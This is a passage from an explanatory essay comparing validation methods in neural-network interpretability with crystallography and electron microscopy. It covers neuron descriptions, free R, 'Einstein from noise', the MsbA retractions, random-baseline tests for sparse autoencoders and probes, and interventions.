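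The V shape shows why a description needs testing. Almost any two things have something in common, so a determined investigator could find one job for nearly any neuron. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), therefore used descriptions to make predictions about another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since a neuron for Colorado has nothing to do with most passages. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They still describe some neurons as genuinely mixed.

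*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. The neuron looks mixed if judged only by these inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

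In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is evidence against arbitrary mixing, because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector. If a neuron stood for cats on some inputs and cars on others, it would have to add both every time, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong one. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts. Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods, although trained classifiers are usually better at detecting harmful text.

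Both views could be partly right, each about a different part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream, where it is needed more, but not in the neurons. One reason given is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, sparse autoencoders could be useful for the residual stream even if they aren't needed for the neurons.

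Even if every unit were clear, there would still be a very large computation to understand. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations for each token in the parts of the model they tested, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Among those with ordinary designs, larger models needed more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Describing each of those 286,000 neurons in ten words would take nearly three million words for a single token, without explaining how the neurons work together.

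## How wrong solutions are caught

An investigator who describes that many neurons will get some of them wrong and needs a way to find out which ones. Crystallographers have the same problem with large molecules. A protein model has thousands of adjustable numbers, so it can fit the data fairly well even if its atoms are in the wrong places.

### The R factor and the free R factor

The usual measure of fit is the R factor,

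R = Σ | |F_measured| − k|F_model| | / Σ |F_measured|,

where the sums run over the reflections and k puts the two sets of amplitudes on the same scale. A perfect fit gives 0. Atoms placed at random give about 59% in a crystal without a centre of symmetry.

A lower R does not always mean a better structure. For the four-site cell with density (3, 1, 0, 0), a model with two equal atoms on the correct sites, (2, 2, 0, 0), has an R of 22%. A model that puts half of the light atom on each side of the heavy one, (3.08, 0.50, 0, 0.50), has an R of 3%. Its arrangement of atoms is wrong, but it has three adjustable densities to fit only three independent intensities. The International Union of Crystallography warns in its reference tables that crystallographers can lower R almost as far as they like by adding parameters or leaving out measurements.

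Axel Brünger proposed a remedy in *Free R value* (1992), after several incorrect models had reached fairly good R factors. The experimenter sets aside some of the reflections, typically 5–10%, and never uses them in refinement, the repeated adjustment of the model to improve its fit. The free R is the R factor for these reflections alone.

Suppose the experimenter with the four-site cell withholds the reflection h = 2. The model with two half-atoms can fit the other reflections perfectly, with densities (3.16, 0.42, 0, 0.42). But it predicts an amplitude of 2.32 for the withheld reflection, and the measured amplitude is 2, so its free R is 16%. A model with two neighbouring atoms can fit the other reflections only if the atoms have densities 3 and 1, and it then predicts the withheld amplitude exactly.

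The test works because the same atoms produce every reflection, so atoms in the wrong places usually give wrong predictions for reflections left out of the fit. It cannot distinguish the two eight-site crystals that have identical intensities, since both have a free R of 0. Because free R is a single number for the whole structure, one misplaced side chain in a large protein hardly changes it.

### Omit maps and borrowed phases

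To check one feature, crystallographers use an omit map. They delete the doubtful atoms from the model, refine the rest, calculate phases from it, and combine these with the measured amplitudes. If density reappears where the atoms were, it must have come from the measurements.

In the symmetric four-site crystal with density (3, 1, 0, 1), a model containing only the heavy atom gives every phase as 0°. Combining these phases with the measured amplitudes produces the map (3, 1, 0, 1), which shows both missing atoms at full strength. In the original cell, (3, 1, 0, 0), the same procedure produces the same false map as guessing zero for every phase, with half of the light atom on each side of the heavy one. The refinement step matters because the remaining atoms may have shifted to fit a false feature, and phases calculated from their shifted positions could make it reappear in the map.

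Crystallographers delete atoms because a map calculated with a model's phases tends to look like the model. In the molecular replacement example, the borrowed phases pulled the light atom's density towards its value in the related crystal. If the borrowed structure is wrong, the map can still seem to confirm it.

Electron microscopists have an extreme demonstration of this, known as "Einstein from noise". When they take images of pure random noise, shift each one to where it best matches a photograph of Albert Einstein, and average them, the result looks like Einstein.

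For example, let the template be a single spike on the first of four sites, and let each image be four random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best match always puts the image's largest number on the first site. The average of many aligned images therefore approaches (1.03, −0.34, −0.34, −0.34), which is a spike, while the average without alignment would approach zero everywhere.

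Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory proved in *Einstein from Noise* (2024) that the average takes on the template's Fourier phases. The mean squared error in the phases falls as 1/M, where M is the number of images, and falls faster for the template's stronger Fourier components. More data therefore makes the false picture more convincing. The amplitudes generally do not match the template's, but the phases are enough to make the template recognisable, as in the picture of the duck and the cat.

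This was a practical worry in 2013, when a published structure of an HIV molecule prompted four more papers in the same journal. Part of the dispute was whether the images contained the molecule at all. *Structure from Noise* (2025) shows that bias can also enter earlier, when a program uses templates to choose which parts of a micrograph contain molecules. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) extends the analysis from sliding to rotations, which are closer to what a microscopist has to estimate.

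Withholding data at random is harder in electron microscopy because the structure factors can be strongly correlated. *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* describes two accepted safeguards, which are to split the images into halves, process them separately and compare the two maps, or to leave out the fine detail when working out the orientations. The halves have to be independent from the start, because two sets of pure noise aligned to the same photograph of Einstein would both reproduce the photograph and agree very well.

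### The MsbA retractions

MsbA is a bacterial protein that moves lipids across the cell membrane. In 2001 Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published its structure, the first for a large family of transporters involved in drug resistance. It was wrong, and so were the structures in four later papers from the group.

*Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) traces the error to a program written in the laboratory that determined the structure. The laboratory used anomalous scattering, which makes a reflection and its opposite differ slightly in amplitude. The program swapped the two amplitudes, so every difference had the wrong sign.

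The mistake still produced a sensible map because the positions of the heavy atoms are ambiguous at first. A set of positions and its mirror image fit the differences equally well, and experimenters normally choose the one that gives a sensible map. With the signs reversed, the mirror-image positions give the sensible map, which shows a mirror image of the real protein. Jeffrey tested this by reversing the signs in data from a protein of known structure. A standard program's quality score was 73.5% with the correct signs and 73.6% with the reversed ones.

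Those data had a resolution of 1.8 Å, fine enough that it would be hard to miss that the map required amino acids of the wrong handedness. The first MsbA data reached only 4.5 Å, where it is hard to see even which way a helix winds. The group built normal helices into the mirrored map and also connected them in the wrong order, so essentially every atom was misplaced.

| Model of MsbA from *E. coli* | R | Free R |
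|---|---|---|
| Wrong, one copy | 38% | 45% |
| Wrong, 16 copies refined together | 27% | 38% |
| Corrected | 28% | 31% |

The free R of 45% was a warning, since it was at the top of the range for structures at similar resolution. The group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and replaced the single model with 16 overlapping copies. This multiplied the number of parameters by 16 and lowered both R and free R, but the gap between them widened from 7 points to 11.

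The free R was also less independent than it should have been. The crystal had eight nearly identical molecules in each repeating unit, which creates relationships between reflections. The group had chosen the withheld reflections at random, so some were related to those used to fit the model. Jeffrey couldn't say how much this lowered the free R. For MsbA from another bacterium, *Salmonella*, the wrong model had a free R of 33% and the corrected one had 36%, so a reader comparing them by free R alone would have preferred the wrong structure.

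Some biochemists had doubts from the beginning, because their experiments on related proteins pointed to a different arrangement. In *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, Gawrylewski quotes Christopher Higgins of Imperial College London saying that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a more detailed structure of a related transporter, Sav1866, that was incompatible with Chang's. Chang then traced the problem to the program and retracted three papers that December, and two more retractions followed in 2007. Together, the five papers had been cited 729 times.

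### Autoencoders with random parts

Reconstruction error is the closest thing to an R factor for a sparse autoencoder, and it has the same weakness, as the tests with artificial features showed. A poor fit is harder to excuse than in crystallography, because none of the error comes from noisy measurements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that observations of a network are exact and perfectly repeatable.

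Korznikov and colleagues also looked for this weakness in a real model, Gemma-2-2B. They trained ordinary autoencoders with 73,728 features, and compared them with three kinds that could not learn properly:

- The feature directions were random and stayed fixed.
- The directions started out random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, was random apart from its thresholds.

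The second kind did almost as well as ordinary, fully trained autoencoders. In one comparison it accounted for 79% of the variance, against 85% for the ordinary autoencoder. A language model given descriptions of its features predicted which passages would activate them with 88% accuracy, against 90% for the ordinary autoencoder's features. On a test of editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French, it scored up to 0.78, and ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74.

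However, this kind of autoencoder is not really random. A cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37°, which allows a lot of learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. The two stricter baselines did clearly worse, accounting for only 58% and 60% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on editing. But even fixed random directions matched full training on one standard test, which picks the single feature that best detects a concept such as sentiment. Both reached 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With so many features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

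Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general, and that seems right. A new design that clearly beat all three baselines would be much better supported than one that only reconstructs well.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A harsher check is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which has no learned mechanism to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

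- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the learned vectors for each token
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's vector

For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the feature. In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The trained and randomised versions differed more in the smaller models.

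A likely reason is that random layers preserve much of the structure in their input. The same word always enters as the same vector, so a feature can respond reliably to that word even if the network has learned nothing. The description "responds to the word *river*" is then accurate, but it describes the text and not anything the model has learned to do with it. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in randomised models they mostly still responded to only one or a few.

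Méloux and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test in their paper on "dead salmons". The name comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested so many spots that some matched by chance.

Their test applies one method to the real network and to B randomised copies. The p-value is

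p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1),

so with 100 copies, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the real network. They used it on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations.

| Property | Model | Result against 100 randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer distinguishable |
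| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Final layers clearly better |

Every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, which many researchers would once have reported as a finding. BERT may still represent sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and a larger test might detect it. For place names, the token vectors already predicted the coordinates with an R² of about 0.45 before any layer had acted on them. Random layers reduced this to 0.38 by the end, while the trained layers improved it slightly, so only the difference between the two is evidence of something the layers learned.

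Beating a random network is a weak test, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. The wrong MsbA structure would easily have passed a similar test, because the data came from a real protein and the maps showed real helices.

### New inputs and new interventions

Testing an explanation on new inputs is the obvious counterpart of the free R, but it can miss much more than the free R does. In an example from Méloux and colleagues, two neurons, A and B, each copy the same input bit, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. An explanation that includes only A predicts the output correctly for every possible input, so testing it on withheld inputs would not reveal that it omits B.

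An intervention would show that the explanation is wrong. If the investigator sets B to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1 but the explanation predicts 0. Preferring the simplest explanation would rule out the correct one, which includes both neurons. We know which intervention to try in this network, but finding the right interventions is an open problem in a large network with backup components that become active only in some contexts.

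Ayonrinde and Jaburi would also reject the explanation because it gets a step wrong. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the activations at each layer. Even explanatory faithfulness may not be strict enough for networks that change over time, since the models of the squid nerve tracked one hidden quantity closely and still got its rate of change wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation. Méloux and colleagues reply that even if one exists, researchers still need evidence to identify it, and many circuits can pass the same tests.

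Planted mechanisms avoid this difficulty because the researcher knows the answer. Jeffrey ran a test of this kind by deliberately reversing the signs, and the usual quality scores could not detect the error. The experiments with artificial features showed the same limitation in reconstruction error. But a method that passes such a test can still give a wrong answer about a particular model.

### Knowledge from outside the data

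*Structural biology data archiving* lists questions that a structural biologist should ask before publishing, and treats as most important whether the model explains data and prior knowledge that were not used to build it. Chemical knowledge often has been used to build it. *Ten things I 'hate' about refinement* explains that when the data are too coarse to contradict the expected bond lengths, those lengths reappear in the finished model. Likewise, the normal helices in MsbA were not evidence for the structure, because the group had built them into the model.

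Even a comparison with a known protein can fail to expose a wrong model. One part of MsbA resembles HisP, a protein whose structure was already available. In the *Salmonella* version, the wrong model matched HisP slightly better than the corrected one did, with an average deviation of 1.3 Å over 195 atoms compared with 1.5 Å over 176. Jeffrey suggests that the builders' knowledge of the resemblance may have influenced the model. Biochemical experiments and another group's crystals of a different protein exposed the error.

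Interpretability has early versions of this second kind of check, such as the overlap between Gordon and colleagues' clusters and the features of a sparse autoencoder. But researchers have not agreed on how much overlap would confirm a feature, or how little would require withdrawing one. The results from random networks also suggest that two methods could agree even if neither had found anything the model learned. The field does not yet have a standard framework for evaluating claims, though Barez and colleagues have proposed one.

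Crystallographers can check a structure against independent chemical knowledge. Chemists had measured the lengths of carbon bonds and established the handedness of amino acids in thousands of small molecules before anyone applied this knowledge to a transporter. Neural network researchers have no accepted equivalent, because nobody has comparable measurements of what a correct feature or circuit looks like. In practice, they often rely on whether a description makes sense to a person, but Heap and colleagues obtained sensible descriptions from networks that had never been trained.
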